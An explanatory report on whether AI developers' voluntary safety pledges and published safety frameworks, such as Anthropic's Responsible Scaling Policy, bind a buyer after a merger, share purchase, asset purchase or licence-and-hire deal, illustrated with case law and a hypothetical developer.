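# Do AI safety frameworks and voluntary commitments bind a company that buys the developer?

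## What do AI developers promise, and how are they bought?

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have made public promises about how they will test those models, guard them and release them. Some of the promises sit in pledges that companies signed at the invitation of governments. Others sit in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its own models, such as help with making biological weapons. A few are looser: a statement, say, that the company will open a model's weights to the public. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can run the model.)

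No statute required these promises when the companies made them. Developers also change owners, as when Elon Musk's xAI, which signed a pledge at Seoul in 2024, became part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Whether a buyer has to keep the seller's promises depends on what the seller promised and on the legal form of the sale.

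### The White House commitments

AI companies made the first big set of pledges to the Biden administration in three rounds, which Wang, Huang and colleagues describe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more followed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

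The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promise to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased weights against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promise to build tools that let people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments, to research societal risks such as bias and to work on AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer, are vaguer.

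Both 2023 texts describe all of these commitments as voluntary. In the July preamble, the administration called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", which suggests that it did not consider them already binding.

Both versions include the same single sentence on duration, in which companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". It does not specify whose regulations would count. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, overlaps with the pledges on risk assessment and reporting but does not require developers to study bias or work on cancer. A signatory or its buyer could argue that SB 53 has ended part of the pledge, but would have a hard time arguing that it has ended all of it.

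Neither text mentions a sale, a merger or a change of owner, and this omission can make it unclear which models are in scope after a sale. In July, the commitments that mention particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared new models with the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. If a signatory with a modest best model is bought by a firm with a much stronger one, the combined business might then train a model whose capability falls between the two. That model is in scope if the comparison is with the seller's best model but out of scope if it is with the buyer's, and the text has no rule for deciding which applies.

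Nobody set up a way to check on the signatories either. Wang and colleagues scored them on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

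A zero there means only that the researchers found no published evidence. A company may guard its weights well without publishing how, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. But weights are often what a buyer wants most, and for most signatories, an outsider could not have told before any sale whether the company was keeping its promise to protect them. That leaves little to compare the new owner's conduct with.

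### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The voluntary commitments were the companies' own statements, so he could not revoke them, and Wang and colleagues note that they were "not undone". The Biden administration had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but that ended when it left office.

Between the 2024 election and the inauguration, the news site FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to Biden's voluntary AI pledges. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated that their position had not changed, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with policymakers or about trustworthy AI, but did not confirm that they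 would keep the pledges. In March 2025 Anthropic took the pledges off its website, People of Color in Tech (2025) reported, while a co-founder said, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments."

The 2023 commitments are still in effect under their own terms, because Congress has passed no law that covers the same issues. The texts remain available in an archived copy of the Biden White House website. In practice, each signatory now decides how closely to follow the commitments.

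On September 29, 2026, President Trump published a new accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies are to run "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor test them, and have a committee of each board review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump's phrase suggests that the accord is not legally binding. Its signatories also differ from those of the Biden pledges. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are missing from the 2026 accord, and FedScoop found no public record that xAI ever joined the Biden pledges.

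In August 2026, officials also finalised a voluntary framework for testing new models. They had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it provided for a change of owner.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The British and South Korean governments secured the more demanding text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names sixteen signatories. Nine had already made the White House pledges: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Inflection AI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government's page for the commitments,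 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework must set thresholds, which are levels of risk that the company considers intolerable unless it can reduce them. It must also explain how the company will stay below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is good enough, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is far more specific than anything in the White House texts.

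*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, introduces its list as "voluntary commitments". The list has no end date and no provision for a sale or a successor. Under its clause on change, the companies' approaches "may evolve", and a company that changes course will give its reasons in a public update. The clause covers how a company meets the agreed outcomes, not whether it has to meet them. Even so, a buyer could use it to loosen the framework by publishing a new version with its reasons.

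Signatories to the Seoul text promise to share more detailed information with trusted parties, including their "home governments", and a home government is that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. If an American firm bought a French signatory and moved the signatory's head office to California, that information would go to the US government instead of the French one, without anyone breaking a promise.

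Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all came before the Seoul commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) sets out what the three share. The later list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* adds documents from Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others, including Magic, which was not one of the original sixteen signatories.

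A company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, with or without a sale. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 "to reflect our current understanding of AI", according to its transparency page. The newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* reported that the company had dropped its commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. Anyone who buys a developer also gains the power to change its framework.

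Anthropic now has two such documents, which cover much of the same ground. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, and says its Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy".

Promises about releasing models tend to be even less formal. In the UK government's Seoul press release, the head of the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the United Arab Emirates, described the institute as "committed to open source its large language models". The Seoul text itself contains no such promise, and many release promises are just single sentences in press statements like this one.

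### Four ways to buy a developer

Larch is an imaginary developer that has trained one strong model, published a safety framework and signed the Seoul commitments. A larger company, Corvin, wants what Larch has.

Corvin could propose a merger, which legally combines the two companies. If Larch's shareholders approve the deal, Larch stops existing and Corvin takes on all its assets, debts and contracts. Buyers often use a shell company set up for the deal. If the shell merges into Larch, Larch survives with Corvin as its owner, much as in a share purchase.

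In a share purchase, Corvin buys Larch's shares from its shareholders. Larch remains the same legal person, so its contracts continue, its name stays on the Seoul list, and its framework stays on its website. But by the next day, Corvin may have appointed a new board, and that board may have started writing a new framework.

In an asset purchase, Corvin pays Larch for specific assets, such as the weights, the training code and perhaps the brand. By default, Corvin takes on only the liabilities it agrees to. Larch keeps the cash but no longer has the model, and its owners may well wind it up. The promise never to deploy a dangerous model stays with Larch, and Corvin, which now has the model, never made that promise.

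A licence-and-hire deal gives a company a developer's expertise and the use of its model without transferring ownership of the developer or its assets. Corvin pays for a licence to use Larch's model and offers jobs to the founders and most of the researchers. Larch keeps its weights and its safety framework and remains a signatory to its voluntary commitments, but it may lose the people who could run the tests that the framework describes.

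### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether a commitment "survives" a sale mixes up three separate matters, and Larch's case shows how far the answers can diverge.

One question is whether the promise was a legal obligation. If nobody could enforce Larch's Seoul pledge against Larch, the sale doesn't let anyone enforce it against Corvin, whatever form the deal takes. A "voluntary" pledge could still create legal obligations, since a regulator may treat a false public statement as deception and a company can repeat the pledge in a contract.

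Another question is whether an obligation passes to the buyer. Suppose Larch agreed in a contract with a hospital group to test every new version of its model for dangerous medical advice before supplying it. After a share purchase, Larch still owes that obligation. After a merger, Corvin owes it. After an asset purchase, Corvin generally owes it only if it took on the contract, although there are exceptions under the rules of successor liability, which sometimes make a buyer responsible for the obligations of the business it acquired.

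A statute may impose the duty regardless of any promise. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act places them on the "provider", broadly whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies may sign it to help show that they meet these compulsory duties. Under laws like these, it doesn't matter whether Larch signed anything at Seoul, but it can matter a great deal that Larch, not Corvin, trained the model.

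A single document can raise all three matters. Larch might first post its framework on its website, include it a year later as a clause in the hospital contract, and eventually be required by SB 53 to publish it. If Corvin then buys the weights and deletes the page, the hospital's lawyers and the California attorney general will ask different questions, and Corvin may have a good answer to only one of them.

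## Does a safety framework bind the company that wrote it?

A buyer can inherit an obligation under Larch's safety framework only if someone could have enforced the framework against Larch before any sale.

A sentence that sounds like a promise is a fairer test than a vague framework, which would make the answer too easy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, had several such sentences. It required stronger safeguards for more capable models. One set, the ASL-3 Security Standard, had to protect a model's weights against most would-be thieves, including criminal hackers and terrorist groups. If Anthropic had a model that needed this standard but the company had not yet met it, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability. If a model in training turned out to be that capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training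 until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote defined how to compare the two models.

Suppose Larch copies this sentence into its own framework, reaches the threshold before its security is finished, and keeps training. A regulator might call the sentence deceptive, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Customers, employees, accident victims and shareholders would mostly have to rely on private law. The closest American precedents concern ordinary companies' codes of conduct, staff manuals and public statements, and the details vary by state.

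### Contract

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. A company can make an offer to the whole world. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the English Court of Appeal enforced an advertisement that promised £100 to anyone who used the company's smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza. Mrs Carlill accepted the offer by using the ball.

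Larch's sentence is harder to treat as a contract offer because Larch asks nobody to do anything in return for the pause, so nobody can accept by doing it. A paying customer gives Larch money, but in exchange for the service, and usually on written terms presented as the whole agreement. Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA despite the privacy policy on its website. When passengers sued, a federal court in Minnesota held in 2004 that the policy was not a contract, partly because the passengers did not claim to have read it.

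The leading case on codes of conduct is *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009). Wal-Mart's supply contracts set standards on pay, hours and safety, and gave Wal-Mart the right to inspect its suppliers' factories. Workers from several countries, including China and Bangladesh, argued that Wal-Mart had promised to monitor the factories for their benefit. The federal appeals court disagreed because Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect but had never promised to do so. Larch's "we will pause" is a commitment in a way that "we may inspect" is not, but Larch didn't make that commitment to anyone in particular.

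Employees are in a better position. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's highest court held that an employer could be bound by a promise in its staff manual to dismiss employees only for cause, unless the manual carried a clear disclaimer. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to protect staff who reported breaches of the policy from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. Like the promise in *Woolley*, these benefit identifiable people who give their work in return. If Larch made the same promises and then fired an engineer for reporting the skipped pause, the engineer would have a much stronger claim over the firing than anyone would have over the pause.

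### Promissory estoppel

Under promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a promise made without a bargain if someone relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. In California, the claimant must show a clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance, and a resulting injury.

Companies' public assurances rarely become binding. General Motors won tax breaks from Ypsilanti Township in Michigan for its Willow Run plant, then decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge held the company to its statements about keeping jobs at the plant. In 1993 the state's court of appeals reversed the decision, because a company that promotes its plans while seeking a concession has not necessarily promised anything.

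Larch's promise to pause is clearer than anything General Motors said. The best claimant might be a researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of that promise and can prove how much pay she gave up. Larch would answer that her reliance was unreasonable, since the same document allowed the company to change it. Even if she won, a court would probably award her some money but not stop the training run.

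### Negligence

A negligence claim does not require a promise. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their harm. Suppose thieves steal Larch's weights during the weeks when it should have paused, and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers would show the jury the framework as evidence of what a careful developer does.

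Courts often admit a company's own rules as evidence but do not let them set the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store, and the trial judge told jurors that the store's manual could show what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the test is what a reasonable person would do, and a company may ask more of its staff than that. Holding companies to their own manuals would also give them a reason to write weaker ones.

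The framework would still help the hospital by showing that Larch had foreseen the theft of its weights, and perhaps that it thought the precautions practical. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in its 2025 policy, "We believe these safeguards are achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Other companies' frameworks matter too, because jurors may consider what is customary in an industry. Eleven of the twelve frameworks compared in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, include measures to secure model weights.

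The hospital would find it harder to prove that better security would have stopped these particular thieves, and that Larch owed a duty to strangers whom criminals might harm. The workers in *Doe* also claimed negligence, but the court found that Wal-Mart had not taken on a duty to protect them.

A negligence verdict would enforce Larch's duty to take reasonable care rather than the framework itself. That duty applies whatever Larch has published, and Larch could follow a weak framework completely and still be negligent.

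### Securities law

Investors can sue a company over false statements under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The rule also covers private sales of shares, so a developer can face such a claim even if it isn't listed on a stock market.

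A company that breaks a promise has not necessarily made a false statement. When it publishes a code of conduct, for example, it is not telling investors that everyone always obeys the code. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned after an investigation found that he had breached the company's standards of business conduct, and shareholders sued over the company's earlier praise for those standards. The appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, calling such a code "inherently aspirational".

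Statements of fact about safety are legally riskier. After an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners in 2010, a federal court let investors go ahead with a suit over the company's claims about its safety record, including its reported accident rate. A promise can also be fraudulent. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that a company committed fraud by selling an option that it secretly intended never to honour. If Larch's directors had already agreed among themselves that they would never pause, emails showing this would matter more than the framework's wording.

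The rules are stricter for a company making an initial public offering. Investors who buy in the offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The statutory protection for cautiously worded predictions does not cover these offerings.

Anthropic's registration statement, which became public in October 2026, has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning about "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the filing gives the company "wiggle room" on its founding commitment. These disclosures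 protect the company, because investors who were told it will not slow down alone can hardly claim they expected it to.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the filing also shows who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. The filing's account of who holds the authority is a statement of fact that could be false. A shareholder who proved it false would win compensation for a fall in the share price, but could not make anyone pause a release.

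### The right to amend

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document". Microsoft expects that scientific advances may "remove the need for existing requirements". Magic, a developer of coding models, may raise its danger thresholds if its board approves. These clauses weaken contract claims, because a promise that a company can drop at will is arguably not a promise. They also weaken estoppel claims, because it is hard to rely reasonably on a statement that the company has reserved the right to delete.

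Anthropic, however, limited its freedom to change its framework. Under its 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up. Anthropic also promised to "update the public version of the RSP before any changes take effect". Taken literally, this meant it would follow each version until it published the next. If Larch had the same clause, skipped its pause on a Monday and published an amendment that Friday, it would have broken its promise for four days.

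A company can sometimes end a policy even if the policy is binding. In 1986 Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other positions if their jobs were eliminated, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992, and some of the managers sued. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled against them. It accepted that such a policy could be a contract while in effect, but held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits.

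The amendment clause may be the most useful clause in Larch's framework for Corvin, because Corvin's new board could rewrite the framework. By contrast, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, so someone who bought up the ordinary shares might be unable to rewrite the policy against the founders' wishes. Anthropic has to consult the Trust on changes to the policy, but the clause requiring this gives the Trust no veto.

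### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic introduced its policy in September 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. By 2025 the policy set out steps for a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of comparable models. Anthropic said it should rarely need the harsher steps.

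Under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

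Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says about the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The old policy would have required security strong enough to keep out state-backed thieves once models reached a higher level of capability, but the new one only recommends this to the industry.

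Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover the company's public models and some internal ones, and in them Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must use an outside reviewer only if a report covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out a significant amount.

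A few promises to delay remain in an appendix. Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will also delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply, which would make a breach very hard to prove.

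The company amended the policy four more times by July. In April it stated that it could also pause in other circumstances, which the policy's web page calls a clarification (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the July text, words this as "we would strongly consider pausing". A court could not enforce that wording, because a company can strongly consider pausing and then decide against it. Another April amendment was more substantial, giving the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

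### The argument over the revision

In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of circumstances. Its thresholds had not produced the clear warnings it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the next levels alone.

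Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the old policy worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable. It pushed many teams at Anthropic to make models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he doubts they would otherwise have managed. But the next targets included protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, which he thought would mean pausing development, potentially for years, or something close to it.

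Karnofsky also worried about how the threat of a pause affected the company's judgement. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would seriously damage the company, people would want to find that it had not. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He thought that a pause by one company, on ambiguous evidence, would look like crying wolf and encourage its rivals. He would rather have a company publish an honest account of its risks than follow a rule that distorts the account.

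Karnofsky concedes that people had good reason to see the old policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression, though he points out that it had always been able to revise the policy. He also writes that he does not believe any frontier AI company will pause by itself for a significant time because of a policy like this. If directors of developers that still publish a pause clause privately agree with him, the clause starts to look like the option in *Wharf*, which the seller secretly intended not to honor.

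The sharpest reply came from a commenter who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and had invited him to hold it to the thresholds. He called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He said he had also told employees that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would eventually change the requirement, but they had dismissed this. He added that other people had made plans assuming the model weights would be safe.

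Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier remarks the commenter had quoted, answered that he had been rebutting a claim that the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause. "It was very clear, right in the text!" he wrote. He considered whether the company might later change the text a separate matter. The commenter compared this to a website that tells a worried user its privacy policy forbids it to share private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them all. Pointing to the amendment clause, the commenter argued, would not satisfy that user.

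The commenter has a strong complaint about honesty, at least against the employees who gave firm assurances without mentioning the exits, but a much weaker legal case. A court would ask whether those employees had authority to make promises for Anthropic and what he lost by believing them. Being misled about a company's intentions is not enough without a measurable loss.

Williams and Freund started out critical and became more positive. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have hurt it more than publishing a worrying report. They also fear that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adding the new reports, and they note that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a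 commitment the company would not keep.

### Sentences that an outsider could check

Much of a typical framework is a statement of intent. Companies write that they "aim", "expect" or "strive" to do things, address the text to the world at large and keep the right to rewrite it. A judge who followed the Hewlett-Packard decision could easily call most of it aspirational. That would be even easier with the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which opens by calling itself a voluntary framework.

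Other sentences have a date, a number, a named officer or a defined trigger, so someone could check whether the company kept them. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they scored the White House signatories. Each company that signed the Seoul commitments also promised to publish a framework, which is simple to check. By December 2025 twenty companies had signed, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks, in addition to similar documents from companies such as IBM and Samsung. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

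Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, and METR recorded what the companies wrote down. Neither method can show whether a company would stop training when its own policy required it to, and neither measures what a lawsuit would.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and reported several lapses on the policy's web page. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one set was not designed to provide the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It could identify them only because the first policy was so specific. A new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin.

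## Which obligations pass to the buyer in each kind of deal?

Before Corvin makes an offer for Larch, Corvin's lawyers list what Larch owes to others. The list includes Larch's safety framework, its Seoul pledge, and its contract with the hospital group, which has a clause on testing new versions. It also includes an agreement that lets a government testing institute examine, before release, any new model that "the company" develops. Either side can end that agreement on thirty days' notice. The last item is a lawsuit by a patient's family, who are suing Larch because an earlier version of the model told the patient to stop taking a heart drug.

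How many of these obligations pass to Corvin depends mostly on state corporate law, which legislators and judges developed for ordinary debts such as unpaid invoices and injury claims. Under that law, it matters which company owes the obligation after the deal, and it matters little which company holds the model weights.

### Mergers

Most large American start-ups incorporate in Delaware. Under section 259 of the Delaware Code, *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations following merger* (2025), merging companies stop existing separately, and the survivor takes over their property, debts, liabilities and duties. Anyone can enforce these against the survivor as if it had taken them on itself. Because the section covers duties, Corvin would inherit the promise to run the hospital's tests as well as the bills for past work. Under section 261, pending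 lawsuits continue, and the survivor can replace the old company as defendant.

Nevada, where Elon Musk incorporated xAI, has much the same rule. Under section 92A.250 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the surviving company has all the liabilities of the companies that merged into it, and a pending case may continue as if no merger had happened.

A merger can widen an existing legal duty, though it cannot turn the framework or the Seoul pledge into one. Under its agreement, the testing institute may examine any new model that "the company" develops. After the merger the company is Corvin, which may develop a dozen models a year that Larch had nothing to do with. Read literally, the agreement now covers all of them. Corvin would argue that the parties meant only Larch's models, and a judge might well agree. But Corvin probably wouldn't wait for a ruling, because it can end the agreement with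 thirty days' notice.

Large buyers rarely merge a developer into themselves. Corvin could instead set up a shell company and merge Larch into it. The shell would then hold everything Larch had, including the lawsuit, and Corvin would own the shell. Lawyers often prefer to merge the shell into Larch, so that Larch survives as the party to its contracts, because many contracts forbid a party to assign them (hand them over to someone else) without consent.

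In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Roche, a drug company, had not needed Meso Scale's permission to acquire the diagnostics firm BioVeris. Meso Scale had an agreement with BioVeris that prohibited assignment "by operation of law or otherwise". But Roche had made the acquisition by merging a shell company into BioVeris, so BioVeris was still the same company with the same rights, even though Roche had since dismissed nearly all of its staff.

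### Share purchases

If Corvin buys Larch's shares, Larch keeps its obligations, just as it would if a shell company merged into it. Larch is therefore still the defendant in the family's lawsuit. As a shareholder, Corvin can normally lose only what it has invested.

That protection covers Corvin as Larch's owner, but not for what Corvin does itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that its subsidiary had run. The Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it controls the subsidiary, but is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself. The hospital has a claim against Larch if Larch's managers skip the hospital's tests. But if Corvin's own engineers decide to release the model untested and a patient dies, the patient's family may have a claim against Corvin too.

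The directors Corvin appoints can give notice to the testing institute as easily as they can rewrite the framework. They need the hospital's agreement to change its contract, but they can decline to renew it.

Corvin can also avoid testing of future models, without breaching the testing agreement, by training them all in a different subsidiary. The agreement would remain in force, but Larch would develop nothing new for the institute to examine. Moving Larch's existing weights to a sister company would be riskier. If Larch received nothing for them, its creditors could challenge the transfer because it would leave them with claims against an empty company.

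### Asset purchases

Herbert Ray fell off a ladder in March 1969 and sued the company that had bought the ladder maker's business. The Alad Corporation, which made the ladder, had sold its factory, inventory, name and goodwill the previous July for more than $207,000 in cash, and had dissolved within two months. The buyer took the Alad name and kept making the same ladders with the same factory workers and sales representatives, and nobody told the customers about the change.

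The Supreme Court of California's *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977) starts from the default rule in most American states that a company buying another's assets does not take on its liabilities. This rule has the advantage of "promoting the free availability and transferability of capital". It has four classic exceptions: the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, the deal amounts to a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the deal was a fraudulent attempt to escape the seller's debts.

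**Assumption.** The firm that bought Alad's business agreed to pay for materials already on order and to fill customers' unfinished orders. Neither side had discussed injuries from old ladders, so the court found no agreement to cover them. A court would likewise ask whether Corvin had agreed to take on each of Larch's contracts. If Corvin takes over the hospital contract for the revenue, it also takes on the testing clause. An assumption can be implied, so lawyers suing Corvin would search its press releases for statements such as "we will honour Larch's commitments to its users". A court would want evidence that Corvin meant to take on particular obligations, and a general promise in a launch announcement probably would not be enough.

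A court can treat a deal as a **de facto merger** whatever the parties call it. In *Shannon v. Samuel Langston Company*, a federal case from Michigan that the California court discussed, the buyer paid entirely in its own shares. The seller promptly distributed them to its shareholders and liquidated, so its owners owned part of the buyer and its creditors had nobody left to sue. Alad's sale was different because the buyer paid cash that was available to creditors. Corvin therefore has a reason to be careful about paying for Larch in Corvin shares, although founders may prefer shares to cash.

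The **mere continuation** exception applies when a seller reappears under a new name. In *McClellan v. Northridge Park Townhome Owners Association* (2001), a contractor won a judgment against an association of townhouse owners in Los Angeles. The owners had meanwhile set up a new association with the same members to replace the old one, and the court made the new association pay.

In California, keeping the same workers and product is not enough to make a buyer liable for the seller's debts. The court in *Ray* said that earlier cases had held buyers liable because they paid an inadequate price, shared officers, directors or shareholders with the seller, or both. In *Franklin v. USX Corp* (2001), a case about a cancer linked to asbestos at a wartime shipyard, the trial judge held the steel company USX liable on every ground except fraud. The appeal court reversed because USX's corporate forerunners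 had paid an adequate price in cash. So Corvin could hire Larch's whole research staff, keep the model's name and still owe Larch's creditors nothing, provided it paid a fair price. Some courts are stricter. In 1974 a federal appeals court in Boston held a buyer liable for the seller's old product because it had carried on the same enterprise, although it had paid a fair price at arm's length.

The fraud exception covers deals designed to leave known creditors with nothing. As evidence of fraud, the family suing Larch would look for a suspiciously low price or the same people on both sides of the sale. Choosing an asset purchase to avoid unknown liabilities is ordinary legal planning, and nobody accused Alad's buyer of more than that.

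### The product-line rule

None of the four exceptions applied to Ray's case, so the court made a new one. It held that a buyer which takes over a manufacturing business and continues its product line can be strictly liable for defects in units the seller made, meaning the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

The court gave three reasons. The sale and dissolution had virtually destroyed Ray's chances of recovering anything from the original company. The new Alad had the designs, the staff and the records, so it could estimate the risk, insure against it and spread the cost among new customers. It was also fair for a company that profited from Alad's reputation to accept the burden that came with it.

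Other courts have applied the rule sparingly. According to Stanley (1998), writing for the law firm Reed Smith, a California court found a buyer liable under it that year for only the second time, more than twenty years after *Ray*. In *Lundell v. Sidney Machine Tool Co* (1987), an appeal court refused to apply it because the case did not meet the three conditions. Most other states have not adopted the rule.

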